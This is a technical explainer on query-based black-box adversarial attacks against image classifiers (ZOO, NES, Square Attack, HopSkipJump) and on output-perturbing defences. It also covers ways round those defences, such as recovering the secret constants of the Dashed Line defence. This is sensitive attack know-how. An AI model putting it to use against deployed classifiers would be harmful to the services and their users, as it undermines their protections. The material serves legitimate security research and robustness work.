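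Scaling a perturbation down to a smaller norm makes it harder to see, but norms are a poor way to compare the visibility of different patterns. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, likewise conclude that perturbation norms capture human perception inadequately. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, their smoothed perturbation had a larger L2 norm than the Carlini–Wagner one. After they amplified local contrast in both images, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation became visible, but they could still see no trace of their own.

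## Losses for attacks that can only query the target

An attacker who can query the target doesn't depend on transfer, because each query measures the loss on the target itself. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10. Its query attack produced the chosen label in 96.8% of cases, while Carlini–Wagner examples made on a surrogate did so in 5.3%. The surrogate was weak, since its training began with only 150 images, but the gap is very large.

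A query returns the value of a loss but not its gradient. The attacker has to estimate a direction from these values, which is much harder with some losses than with others.

### Three ways to replace the gradient

ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, nudges one pixel value up and then down and divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two probes:

ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

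Here eᵢ is 1 for pixel value i and 0 for all others, and h is 0.0001. Estimating a full gradient for Inception-v3 would take 536,406 queries, two for each pixel value. ZOO therefore updates only 128 randomly chosen values in each step. On ImageNet it also optimized a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to cover the image. With 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries, it fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of images at a mean L2 distortion of 1.20. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it on 100% of images at a mean distortion of 0.37.

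Changing all the pixel values at once is much cheaper. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used an estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws n random directions uᵢ with normally distributed entries and probes both ways along each:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ ( f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ) ) · uᵢ

The gradient estimate weights each direction by how steeply the loss rises along it, with a negative weight if the loss falls. Each step takes 2n queries, regardless of image size. The attack then follows the sign of the estimate within a fixed perturbation budget. Against Inception-v3, with a budget of 0.05 and random target labels, it succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries.

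Each NES estimate of the gradient is poor. With n directions in d dimensions, its cosine with the true gradient is typically about √(n/(n + d)), or 0.014 for 50 directions on Inception-v3. This is no better than the cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured between the gradients of different networks. But the errors in the NES estimate are random and new at every step, so they tend to cancel over many steps. A surrogate's gradient differs systematically from the target's, and repeating the step doesn't remove the difference.

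Random search does without a gradient altogether. In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues start by adding vertical stripes to the image, with every pixel value shifted by the full budget up or down. At each step they pick a random square, shift all its values in each colour channel to one end of the budget, and query the result once:

keep x_new if L(x_new) < L(x), otherwise keep x

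The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 0.05, the attack needed 73 queries on average for ResNet-50 and 197 for Inception-v3. Bandits, which improves on NES by assuming that neighbouring pixels and successive steps have similar gradients, needed 727 and 957 respectively. Most of the saving comes from the shape of the changes rather than the loss. When the attack altered the same number of pixels at scattered positions, the average for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339.

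Queries take time and can also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues report that one commercial image classifier costs at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, estimating one full gradient with ZOO's formula would cost about $1,280, and the median NES attack would cost about $22.

### Why the loss matters more under queries

Suppose the target gives the cat photograph's true class a probability of 0.9999 and "dog" the remaining 0.0001. The logit gap is then 9.21. A probe that narrows this gap by 0.01 lowers the probability of "cat" by

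0.9999 × 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000001

Cross-entropy for the true class also changes by only about 0.000001, because −log p is nearly equal to 1 − p when p is close to 1. The gap between the two log-probabilities changes by the full 0.01, which is ten thousand times as much.

The reason is that this gap equals the logit gap. By the definition of softmax, the log-probability of any class i is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

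The last term is the same for every class, so it drops out when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log p_y − log p_k = z_y − z_k

The logarithm also preserves the ranking, so the class with the second-highest probability has the second-highest logit. An attacker who receives all the probabilities can therefore compute Carlini and Wagner's margin loss exactly, without the logits.

ZOO's loss is this margin loss written in log-probabilities. For an untargeted attack it is

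f(x) = max( log p_y − max over k ≠ y of log p_k, −κ )

Chen and colleagues call the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and the logarithm reduces that dominance while keeping the classes in order. They report no results without it, but their reasoning is mathematically sound, and there is a stronger argument than the one they give. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so the logarithm removes the effect of softmax entirely.

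A tiny derivative does little harm to a white-box attack that uses only the gradient's sign, but a query attacker has to estimate it by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. If the logit gap changes at a rate of 0.001 per unit of pixel value, ZOO's two probes give gaps that differ by 2 × 10⁻⁷ and probabilities of "cat" that differ by 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Since 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, the two probabilities of "cat" would normally be identical. The probability of "dog" changes by the same tiny amount, but 32-bit numbers near 0.0001 are only about 7 × 10⁻¹² apart, so the change could still be barely detectable with the logarithmic version, provided the network's internal arithmetic preserves it.

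### Rounded outputs and rounded images

Many services round their scores, and then the logarithm no longer helps. In the example, a service that rounds to four decimals returns 0.9999 for "cat" and 0.0001 for "dog". A probe that narrows the logit gap by 0.01 returns the same two numbers, so both the raw gap and the logarithmic gap appear unchanged. The score for "dog" rises to 0.0002 only when its probability passes 0.00015, which requires narrowing the logit gap by about 0.41 (log 1.5). The logarithmic gap then jumps by 0.69.

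Rounding is worse for classes whose probabilities round to zero. In ZOO's hardest demonstration, the attack had to get a picture of a bagel classified as a "grand piano", a class that started with a probability of 0.000006. With probabilities rounded to four decimals, this class would show as zero until its probability had grown more than eightfold. ZOO defines log 0 as minus infinity, so the loss would be infinite for both probes and their difference would be undefined.

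Rounding the input causes a similar problem. ZOO's h of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one 8-bit level, so if a service accepts only ordinary 8-bit images, rounding would remove the probe before the image reached the network.

Larger probes get around both kinds of rounding, but they make a finite difference less accurate because its error grows with h². Random search doesn't have this trade-off. A step of the Square Attack can change every value in a square by twice the budget, about 25 levels at a budget of 0.05, so it is much more likely to change a rounded score.

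### Losses that matter only through their ordering

The three methods use different information from the loss.

| Attack | Queries per step | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 256 for 128 pixel values | The size of each difference |
| NES | 2n for n random directions | The relative sizes of the differences |
| Square Attack | 1 | Which of two images has the lower loss |

Random search uses only the ordering of loss values, so replacing the loss with any increasing function of it does not change the search's decisions. For example, lowering the true class's probability is the same attack as lowering its logarithm. The size of the change in probability, whether 0.01 or 0.000001, does not matter as long as the outputs are precise enough to distinguish the two images being compared.

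For an NES attack that uses one class's probability, it makes little difference whether the loss is the probability pₜ or its logarithm. The gradient of pₜ is pₜ times the gradient of log pₜ, so both have the same direction, and an update that uses only the gradient's sign discards the factor pₜ. This may be why the raw probability of the chosen label worked so well for Ilyas and colleagues. The equivalence holds only when the probes are small and the target's outputs are precise, and momentum built from raw gradients weakens it.

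Two losses that treat the classes differently can disagree even about the ordering. Suppose the target gives "cat", "dog" and "fox" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the attacker has two candidate changes:

| Candidate | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cross-entropy for cat | Log-probability gap, cat to dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

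An attack that raises cross-entropy selects A, because A lowers the probability of "cat" more, while an attack that uses the margin loss selects B, which is closer to changing the label. With only two classes, both losses would rank A and B the same way, because each probability would determine the other.

### Cross-entropy against margin loss

In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran the Square Attack on ResNet-50 with cross-entropy and with the margin loss, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 15,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin loss. The median number of queries was similar, at 335 for cross-entropy and 366 for the margin loss, so the margin loss mainly helped on difficult images.

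Random search uses only the order of the scores, so the flatness of cross-entropy can't explain this result unless some scores were too close for the computer's arithmetic to separate. Tariolle and Yger attribute the difference to "class drift". Over thousands of choices like the one between A and B, an attack that only lowers the true class's probability may raise one wrong class for a while and then another, without bringing any of them to the top.

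They tested this by running the attack briefly with cross-entropy and then switching to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class scored highest. This raised the success rate of cross-entropy to 98.0%. The same switch helped SimBA, a random search that keeps small changes if they lower the true class's probability. Its success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 43% to 70% with a limit of 10,000 iterations. Targeting a randomly chosen wrong class instead reduced the rate to 14%, so the benefit depends on choosing a class that is already close.

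These experiments used about 100 images, and 98.7% is not a whole number of successes out of 100, so the margin loss may have been tested on a slightly different set. A difference of nearly 14 percentage points is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be typical. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the Square Attack with cross-entropy already fooled AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a ViT on every image, so a better loss could not raise the success rate. Switching losses also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks.

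Bandits did not benefit from the switch, which Tariolle and Yger take as a sign that estimating a gradient already supplies a direction. The derivatives from the surrogate attacks support this interpretation, since the gradient of cross-entropy acts most strongly on the leading wrong class. But Bandits succeeded on only 25% of images on ResNet-50, even when given a suitable target class in advance, so this test had little power to show a benefit.

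By the identity above, any attack that receives the full set of probabilities can compute the margin loss without access to the logits. SimBA, for example, could compare log-probability gaps without extra queries. Tariolle and Yger also argue that an attacker cannot simply replace their method with the margin loss because that loss needs logits, but this is wrong for such attacks.

In targeted attacks the preference is reversed, and cross-entropy is favored over the margin loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues first tried the targeted margin loss, which raises the chosen class's score relative to that of the highest-scoring other class, and found that it wasted queries, especially on ImageNet. They suspect that the highest-scoring other class keeps changing, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out. They switched to cross-entropy for the chosen class, which takes all the other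 classes into account, and reached 100% success on Inception-v3 with an average of 4,584 queries. They don't report figures for the margin loss, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The two findings are compatible. An untargeted attack needs only one wrong class to score higher than the correct one, so it makes sense to concentrate on the nearest. A targeted attack has to raise the target class above all the others, and lowering the score of one class at a time may let another rise. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) likewise uses a margin loss for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones.

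### Distance as the objective when only the label is visible

If the target returns only its top label, every loss built on scores becomes a step function, with one value where the label is the original class and another where it isn't. Small changes to the input that don't change the label leave the loss unchanged, so the attacker can't use them to tell which direction to search.

Ilyas and colleagues recovered a graded score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the network gave the chosen label. An image deep inside that label's region keeps the label under most of the noise, while one near the edge often loses it. Computing each score takes many queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

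Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, changed the question instead. For a direction θ starting at the original image x₀, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label

and search for the direction with the smallest g. A small change of direction usually changes this distance only slightly, so g is continuous even though the label is not. In the one-dimensional example with a gap of 2 − 4s, the distance is 0.5. In another direction, where the gap is 2 − 5s, it is 0.4. As long as the gap falls in a straight line, the shortest distance lies in the direction where it falls fastest, which is the direction a white-box attacker would get from the gradient.

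This objective has no attack loss or penalty weight because every candidate image lies on the boundary, which leaves only the distortion to minimize.

The attacker finds g by binary search, moving outward while the label is still correct and inward when it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues then estimate the gradient of g from random directions u:

ĝ = ( g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ) / β · u

with β = 0.005, averaged over 20 directions. This is expensive, because each value of g takes a whole search. At a distance of 4, narrowing an interval of 1% of that distance to 0.0001 takes 9 queries, plus at least 2 to find the interval. The 21 distances for one gradient then cost about 230 queries. The search also has to be precise, since dividing by β multiplies any error in g by 200.

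On ResNet-50, the attack reached an average L2 distortion of 6.98 with 71,100 queries and 3.11 with 237,342, compared with 1.94 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. It also works on models without gradients, such as boosted decision trees.

### Directions from yes-or-no answers

HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, avoids measuring a distance for every probe. It starts from an image that the target already mislabels and repeats three steps:

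1. Move towards the original image by binary search until the current image lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Add B small random changes, one at a time, and record whether each result has a wrong label.
3. Combine the answers into a direction, and step that way, halving the step until the result still has a wrong label.

Write φ_b = 1 if probe b gets a wrong label and −1 if it doesn't, u_b for its random direction of length 1, and φ̄ for the average answer. The estimated direction is

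v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ_b ( φ_b − φ̄ ) · u_b

Near the boundary, a probe usually gets a wrong label if it points even slightly away from the correct label's region. Adding the successful directions and subtracting the failed ones reinforces the component that points away from that region, while the other components tend to cancel. Subtracting φ̄ corrects for a starting point that is not exactly on the boundary. If 70 of 100 probes succeed, φ̄ is 0.4, so each success has weight 0.6, each failure has weight −1.4, and the weights sum to zero.

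The first estimate of the direction uses 100 probes, and later ones use more. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the suggested precision requires about 26 queries per binary search under the L2 norm, so most queries are spent estimating the direction. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. Boundary Attack, an earlier method, takes random steps along the boundary and keeps those that move closer to the original image.

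| Queries | Boundary Attack | Distance objective (Cheng and colleagues) | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

Targeted attacks remained much harder, and HopSkipJump's median was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. It is less clear which of the two older methods is better. Boundary Attack is ahead at 20,000 queries here, but Cheng and colleagues found their own method better with budgets of 70,000 queries and more.

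HopSkipJump's suggested probe length is the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. At a distance of 10, this changes a typical pixel value by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, far less than one 8-bit level. This could be a problem in practice, because a service that accepts only 8-bit images would need larger probes, which make the estimate less reliable.

For label-only attacks, the argument over cross-entropy and margin loss disappears. Any loss that changes sign at the boundary gives the same yes-or-no answers.

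### Defences that alter the scores

Score-based attacks depend on small differences between outputs, so a defender can corrupt those differences without retraining the network. The simplest way is to add random noise to the outputs, as *Output Randomization* (2021) proposes. ZOO estimates a derivative by subtracting two logit gaps and dividing by 0.0002. If the noise in each gap has a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimate has an error of about 70, while the derivative itself may be only 0.001. The noise would affect the Square Attack far less, because it can reverse a comparison only when two images have nearly the same loss. If the noise is new each time, an attacker can reduce it by repeating a query and averaging the answers.

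*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all the logits by a random positive factor for each query, which keeps the classes in order but distorts the gaps between them. If a change to the image narrows the true gap from 2.0 to 1.8, and the factors for the two queries are 1.0 and 1.2, the attacker sees 2.0 and 2.16 and rejects a good step. An attacker could plausibly get around this by minimizing a ratio of two gaps, which doesn't depend on the factor. With logits of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", the gap from "cat" to "dog" is two thirds of the gap from "cat" to "fox" whatever the factor. The ratio would still reach zero at the boundary between "cat" and "dog".

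A more targeted defence reverses the ordering itself. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, divide the possible values of the logit gap l into intervals of length τ and reflect each value about the middle of its interval:

l_mid = ( floor(l/τ) + ½ ) · τ, l_shown = l_mid − α( l − l_mid )

With the defence's settings of τ = 6 and α = 1, a true gap of 5 appears as 1 and a true gap of 1 appears as 5. An attacker who keeps only changes that lower the displayed gap therefore moves away from the decision boundary, unless a change is large enough to jump to another interval. The predicted label stays the same, but the displayed confidence could be badly wrong. For example, a near tie with a gap of 0.1 would appear as a gap of 5.9. The defence therefore also pulls the top probability towards a calibrated value.

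On CIFAR-10, against the Square Attack with 2,500 queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255, this defence kept a network's accuracy at 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence. But like gradient masking, this defence doesn't remove the adversarial examples, so a transfer attack can still find them.

An attacker who guesses the trick can raise the displayed gap instead of lowering it. The 2022 paper offers a second version for this case, with a wavy curve that reverses the ordering in some places and preserves it in others. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, got around this version with an attack that alternately lowers and raises the displayed loss, switching direction whenever it stops making progress. Accuracy under attack on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

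Their own defence makes the curve discontinuous. Within each interval of length τ, it cuts the true gap into narrow bands and sends alternate bands to two different lines. If r is the distance of the true gap from the bottom of its interval, the displayed value above that bottom is

hτ + (1 − h)r in one set of bands, and hτ − hr in the other

The table compares the reflected gap with this defence at τ = 8 and h = 0.3, the values in one of Fu and colleagues' illustrations.

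| True gap | Reflected gap (τ = 6) | Dashed line (τ = 8, h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 4.4 | 1.6 | 5.48 |
| 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.32 |
| 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.36 |

The reflected gap rises steadily as the true gap falls, so an attacker can make progress by reversing direction. The dashed line jumps up and down, so neither direction is reliable. Fu and colleagues report that this defence outperformed the earlier one even under adaptive attacks.

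However, its protection depends on keeping τ and h secret. The two lines never overlap within an interval, because one lies above hτ and the other below it. An attacker who knows τ and h can see that 5.48 is above 2.4 and recover the true gap as (5.48 − 2.4)/0.7 = 4.4. An attacker with enough queries could perhaps estimate both constants from the pattern of outputs.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) instead optimizes the altered probabilities, while preserving the top class and keeping the total change small. This is meant to increase the number of queries that gradient estimation needs and to make improvements look like setbacks to random search. A small total change can be enough because the logarithm the attacker relies on also amplifies the defender's changes to small probabilities. Most users would not notice if 0.0001 of probability moved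 from "cat" to "dog" in the earlier example, but this changes the log-probability gap by 0.69, as much as 69 of the attacker's probes combined.

None of these changes to the scores affects an attacker who looks only at labels. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump kept every pixel change within 8/255 for around 70% of its adversarial examples. The 2022 paper plays down label-only attacks on the grounds that they need thousands of queries, but these results suggest otherwise. HopSkipJump was tested on different networks from those in the 2022 paper, and they had no defence, but a defence that leaves every label unchanged would not have altered the outcome.

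## What experiments show about penalty weights in gradient-free attacks

In a query attack with a distortion penalty, such as ZOO, each round of a binary search for the penalty weight requires additional queries. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) instead ran such attacks with fixed weights from 0 to 100.

Their attacker sees only the target's output probabilities and looks for the change δ that maximizes

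−log p(y | x + δ) − α‖δ‖₂²

while every pixel change stays between −ε and ε. The first term is the cross-entropy of the true class, and the penalty weight α is attached to the distortion.

Zarzecki and Arabas ran seven optimizers on this objective with default settings. Each started from 500 random perturbations and ran for up to 500 iterations. The genetic algorithm combines pairs of good candidates and alters the results at random. Differential evolution (DE) adds the difference between two candidates to a third, and JADE, SADE and SHADE are versions of DE that adjust their own settings. Grey wolf optimization moves every candidate towards the three best, and INFO uses weighted averages of candidates to guide its search.

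The table gives untargeted success rates in percent against a VGG-like network for CIFAR-10. Slashes separate the rates for budgets ε of 0.1 and 0.2, in that order.

| Optimizer | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 25 / 57 | 61 / 97 | 82 / 92 | 52 / 75 | 34 / 64 |
| Grey wolf | 1 / 10 | 32 / 62 | 65 / 79 | 66 / 78 | 65 / 79 |
| DE | 29 / 60 | 60 / 74 | 49 / 74 | 49 / 73 | 48 / 74 |
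| JADE | 27 / 55 | 51 / 82 | 53 / 74 | 48 / 73 | 44 / 73 |
| SHADE | 26 / 56 | 40 / 90 | 57 / 77 | 39 / 73 | 38 / 71 |
| SADE | 29 / 56 | 38 / 66 | 34 / 69 | 31 / 69 | 35 / 69 |
| INFO | 26 / 53 | 26 / 53 | 23 / 55 | 25 / 55 | 21 / 52 |

No reported success rate exceeds about 5% at a budget of 0.01. On ImageNet, Zarzecki and Arabas attacked a ResNet-18 using only penalty weights of 0 and 0.1. None of these attacks succeeded at a budget of 0.01, and the success rates at the other budgets were as follows.

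| Optimizer | ε = 0.1, α = 0 | ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.2, α = 0 | ε = 0.2, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 55 | 90 | 85 | 100 |
| Grey wolf | 10 | 90 | 15 | 100 |
| DE | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| JADE | 55 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| SHADE | 55 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| SADE | 55 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| INFO | 50 | 50 | 85 | 85 |

Every optimizer except INFO seems to gain from a small penalty, and grey wolf gains most. Zarzecki and Arabas explain that a penalty weight of α = 0.1 pulls the candidates towards smaller perturbations that cross the decision boundary. But the successful perturbations did not get smaller. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.2, raising α from 0 to 0.1 changed the root-mean-square perturbation from 0.111 to 0.112 for the genetic algorithm and from 0.066 to 0.147 for grey wolf.

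### Why the runs without a penalty are suspect

With α = 0, nearly all successful attacks succeeded at iteration 1. If neither the random starting candidates nor their first offspring caused an image to be misclassified, the remaining 499 iterations almost never helped. This is surprising because the optimizer was only maximizing cross-entropy in these runs, so they should have been the strongest attacks.

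The reported objective values point to a problem with the search. For the genetic algorithm on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.2, the best objective value averaged 1.69 with α = 0 and 2.63 with α = 0.1. The penalty can only lower the objective, so the cross-entropy in the penalized runs must have averaged at least 2.63. The unpenalized runs could have used the same perturbations and scored at least as well, so they ended well below the best value they could have reached.

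The size of the grey wolf perturbations suggests why. This method builds each new candidate from the three best. A coefficient controls how far the new candidate strays from their average, and it falls to zero by the end of the run. Uniform random noise between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of ε/√3, and the average of three independent samples has a size of ε/3, which is 0.033 for a budget of 0.1 and 0.067 for a budget of 0.2. The successful grey wolf perturbations with α = 0 were close to these values, measuring 0.0335 and 0.0658 on CIFAR-10, and 0.0331 and 0.0648 on ImageNet.

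Plain averages should appear only near the end of a 500-iteration run, but they would appear at iteration 1 if the run were one iteration long. The runs with α = 0 may therefore have stopped after one iteration by mistake, in which case their success rates measure little more than the effect of random noise. This would also explain grey wolf's very low rates, because averaging three samples weakens the noise. This is only an inference from the published numbers, but running the released code with α = 0 and checking whether all 500 iterations run would test it.

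The samples are also small. All the CIFAR-10 percentages are multiples of 1/77 and all the ImageNet ones are multiples of 1/20, so the tests probably used about 77 and 20 images. If so, the genetic algorithm's rise from 57% to 97% on CIFAR-10 is from 44 images to 75, which is too large to be chance, but the ImageNet rises from 90% to 100% are only two images each. Zarzecki and Arabas describe 100 runs per image, which would normally produce more finely spaced percentages, so the tables seem to count each image once.

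### What the weight multiplied

The formula squares the L2 norm, but the reported objectives fit the plain norm. At α = 100 and a budget of 0.2, the genetic algorithm's average objective on CIFAR-10 is −579. Its successful perturbations had a root-mean-square change of 0.1006, which over 3,072 values gives an L2 norm of 5.58. The plain norm would contribute about −558 to the objective, and the squared norm about −3,100. At a budget of 0.01, the objective is −28.9, where the plain norm would contribute −28.8 and the squared norm −8.3.

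The ImageNet results provide another check. At α = 0.1 and a budget of 0.2, the squared-norm penalty would subtract about 172 from the genetic algorithm's objective. The reported objective of 3.90 would then require a cross-entropy of about 176, which means a probability near 10⁻⁷⁶ for the true class, too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number to represent.

Under the plain norm, the penalty is α times the root-mean-square change times √n, where n is the number of pixel values. √n is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image. With α = 0.1 and a root-mean-square change of about 0.11, the penalty is 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The same weight thus penalizes the same change per pixel seven times as heavily on ImageNet, so α = 0.1 there corresponds to α = 0.7 on CIFAR-10. With a squared norm, the factor would be 49.

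At a budget of 0.01, some attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 but none did on ImageNet, contrary to Zarzecki and Arabas's claim that attacks are uniformly easier on ImageNet at matched budgets and weights. The weights are also not really matched, because the meaning of a given weight depends on image size. Penalizing the root-mean-square change, which they already report as "strength", would remove that dependence.

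### How the positive weights compare

When α is above zero, first successes usually come several iterations into the run, so the search was evidently working for every optimizer except INFO. These runs are a fairer test of the weight. At a budget of 0.2, the genetic algorithm succeeds on 75 images at α = 0.1 but only 49 at α = 100, and SHADE's successes fall from 69 to 55. DE and grey wolf do at least as well at α = 100 as at 0.1.

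A heavy penalty weight can weaken an attack because it changes which candidates survive. Suppose candidate A has a cross-entropy 0.5 higher than candidate B and an L2 norm 0.1 larger. A scores higher than B if 0.5 exceeds 0.1α, which is true at α = 1 but not at α = 10. At α = 100, the search mostly selects for small perturbations, regardless of whether they change the predicted label.

When the penalty weight is high enough, the unaltered image is the best solution to the optimization problem, even though it is useless as an attack. Its cross-entropy is about 0.2 and its penalty is zero, so it scores about 0.2, whereas the genetic algorithm scored −579 at α = 100. INFO came closer to this optimum, with an average of −286, but fooled the network least often, so a better objective value does not necessarily mean a better attack.

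The genetic algorithm's results at a budget of 0.1 are harder to explain. It fooled the network on 47 images at α = 0.1, 63 at α = 1 and 26 at α = 100. Adding the plain-norm penalty back to the average objectives gives a cross-entropy of about 0.9 at α = 0.1 and 2.6 at α = 1. An optimizer that always found the true maximum could not reach a higher cross-entropy under a heavier penalty, so the rise must come from the search, perhaps from when it stops. The rise is therefore poor evidence that 1 is a good weight.

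The penalty also did little to reduce distortion. At a budget of 0.2, raising α from 0.1 to 100 lowered the root-mean-square size of the genetic algorithm's successful perturbations by only 10%, to 0.101, compared with 0.115 for uniform noise. The reduction for SHADE was 28%. A genetic algorithm that recombines random pixel values mostly produces more perturbations of the same size, so there are few smaller ones to select.

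All of these attacks are weak by the standards of the field. A perturbation budget of 0.1 is about 25 levels out of 255, well above the usual 16. Running 500 candidates for 500 iterations takes 250,000 evaluations, while the Square Attack needed fewer than 100 on average for ResNet-50 at half that perturbation budget.

Zarzecki and Arabas chose global optimizers because they believe the problem has many separate optima. As evidence, they ran a local search with many random seeds. The search raises randomly chosen pixel values, keeps a change if the objective does not fall, and stops when the label flips. It then uses binary search to shrink each changed value as far as possible while keeping the wrong label. Different seeds ended at different perturbations, but they would do so even with a linear classifier, whose flat decision boundary has a single point closest to the original image, because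 the search can stop anywhere along the boundary. The experiment therefore does not establish that attacks on deep networks have many local optima, though they probably do.

### A perceptual penalty on learned noise

The attack in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (Li and Chen, 2020) minimizes the untargeted margin loss plus λ·d, where λ is the penalty weight and d measures how different the altered image looks. For d, the paper mostly uses 1 − SSIM, where SSIM is a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Because d is not a sum over pixels, the penalty does not automatically grow with image size.

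The attack learns a probability distribution over changes instead of a single perturbation. In the main version, each pixel can change by −ε, 0 or +ε, with equal starting probabilities. At each step, the attack redraws the changes in a small square covering about 1% of the image, queries the target, and compares the total loss with the best so far. It makes the sampled changes more probable if the loss is lower and less probable if it is higher. The attack needs no gradient of the network or of d, and it stops when the target first returns a wrong label.

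The table shows the results on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. In the last row, the attack searches for a weight between 0 and 1,000 for each image.

| λ | Success rate (%) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 356 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 401 |
| 100 | 97.4 | 0.036 | 0.051 | 1,395 |
| 200 | 92.2 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 2,534 |
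| Searched | 100 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 7,678 |

This trade-off is expected from the objective. Without a penalty, the attack succeeds on every image and needs the fewest queries. A heavier penalty makes the change less visible, but takes more queries and eventually causes failures. Finding a weight for each image restores full success with a tenth of the original distortion, but takes about 20 times as many queries. The contrast with the α = 0 runs of Zarzecki and Arabas is another reason to doubt those runs.

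The noise distribution mattered as much as the penalty weight. Li and Chen kept λ at 10 but replaced the learned distribution with a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. This raised 1 − SSIM from 0.076 to 0.118, higher than with learned noise and no penalty.

They also added the penalty, with λ = 10, to other attacks. It had little effect on the Square Attack on ResNet-50, lowering 1 − SSIM from 0.279 to 0.268 and raising the average number of queries from 62 to 65. The attack's squares use the full perturbation budget, so the penalty can favor few candidates that are less visible, as with the genetic algorithm. For Bandits on Inception-v3, the penalty cut the success rate from 96.5% to 80.0% and reduced 1 − SSIM only from 0.343 to 0.333. With SignHunter, an attack that estimates only the signs of the gradient, the distortion rose from 0.157 to 0.220. A weight tuned on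 one attack may therefore be a poor choice for another, even with the same loss, target and distortion measure.

### Changing the weight after the first success

AutoZOOM, from Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, adjusts the weight within a single run. It minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + λ · f(x + δ)

where f is ZOO's margin loss for a chosen label. Here λ multiplies the attack loss, so a large λ means a light penalty, the opposite of α. At regular intervals, the attack multiplies λ by 10 if it has not yet succeeded and halves it if it has. At the first success, it also resets λ and the optimizer's internal state to their starting values. The interval is 100 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 on ImageNet.

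AutoZOOM also changes the number of queries per step after its first success. Before that, it estimates the gradient from one random direction, which takes two queries. Afterwards, it can average estimates from several directions, because reducing the distortion while keeping the adversarial label needs a more accurate gradient. On ImageNet, the benefit of using more directions levelled off at four.

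Tu and colleagues tried three starting weights. The table gives their results for targeted attacks on MNIST, where each weight had a 100% success rate. Distortion is the L2 distortion per pixel, in thousandths.

| Starting λ | Queries to first success | Distortion at first success | Queries to reach a distortion of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,428 | 4.54 | 3,861 |
| 1 | 730 | 4.13 | 1,971 |
| 10 | 510 | 4.67 | 4,855 |

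A hundredfold difference in the starting weight changed how many queries the attack used, but not whether it succeeded. If λ starts too low, the penalty hinders the attack for the first few hundred iterations. If λ starts at 10, the attack succeeds soonest but takes longest to reach low distortion, probably because repeatedly halving λ down to about 1 takes more than 300 iterations.

A weakness of this rule is that λ can only fall after the first success. If λ starts too low for the image, the perturbation may then shrink until the correct label returns. The attack still keeps the least distorted successful image it found.

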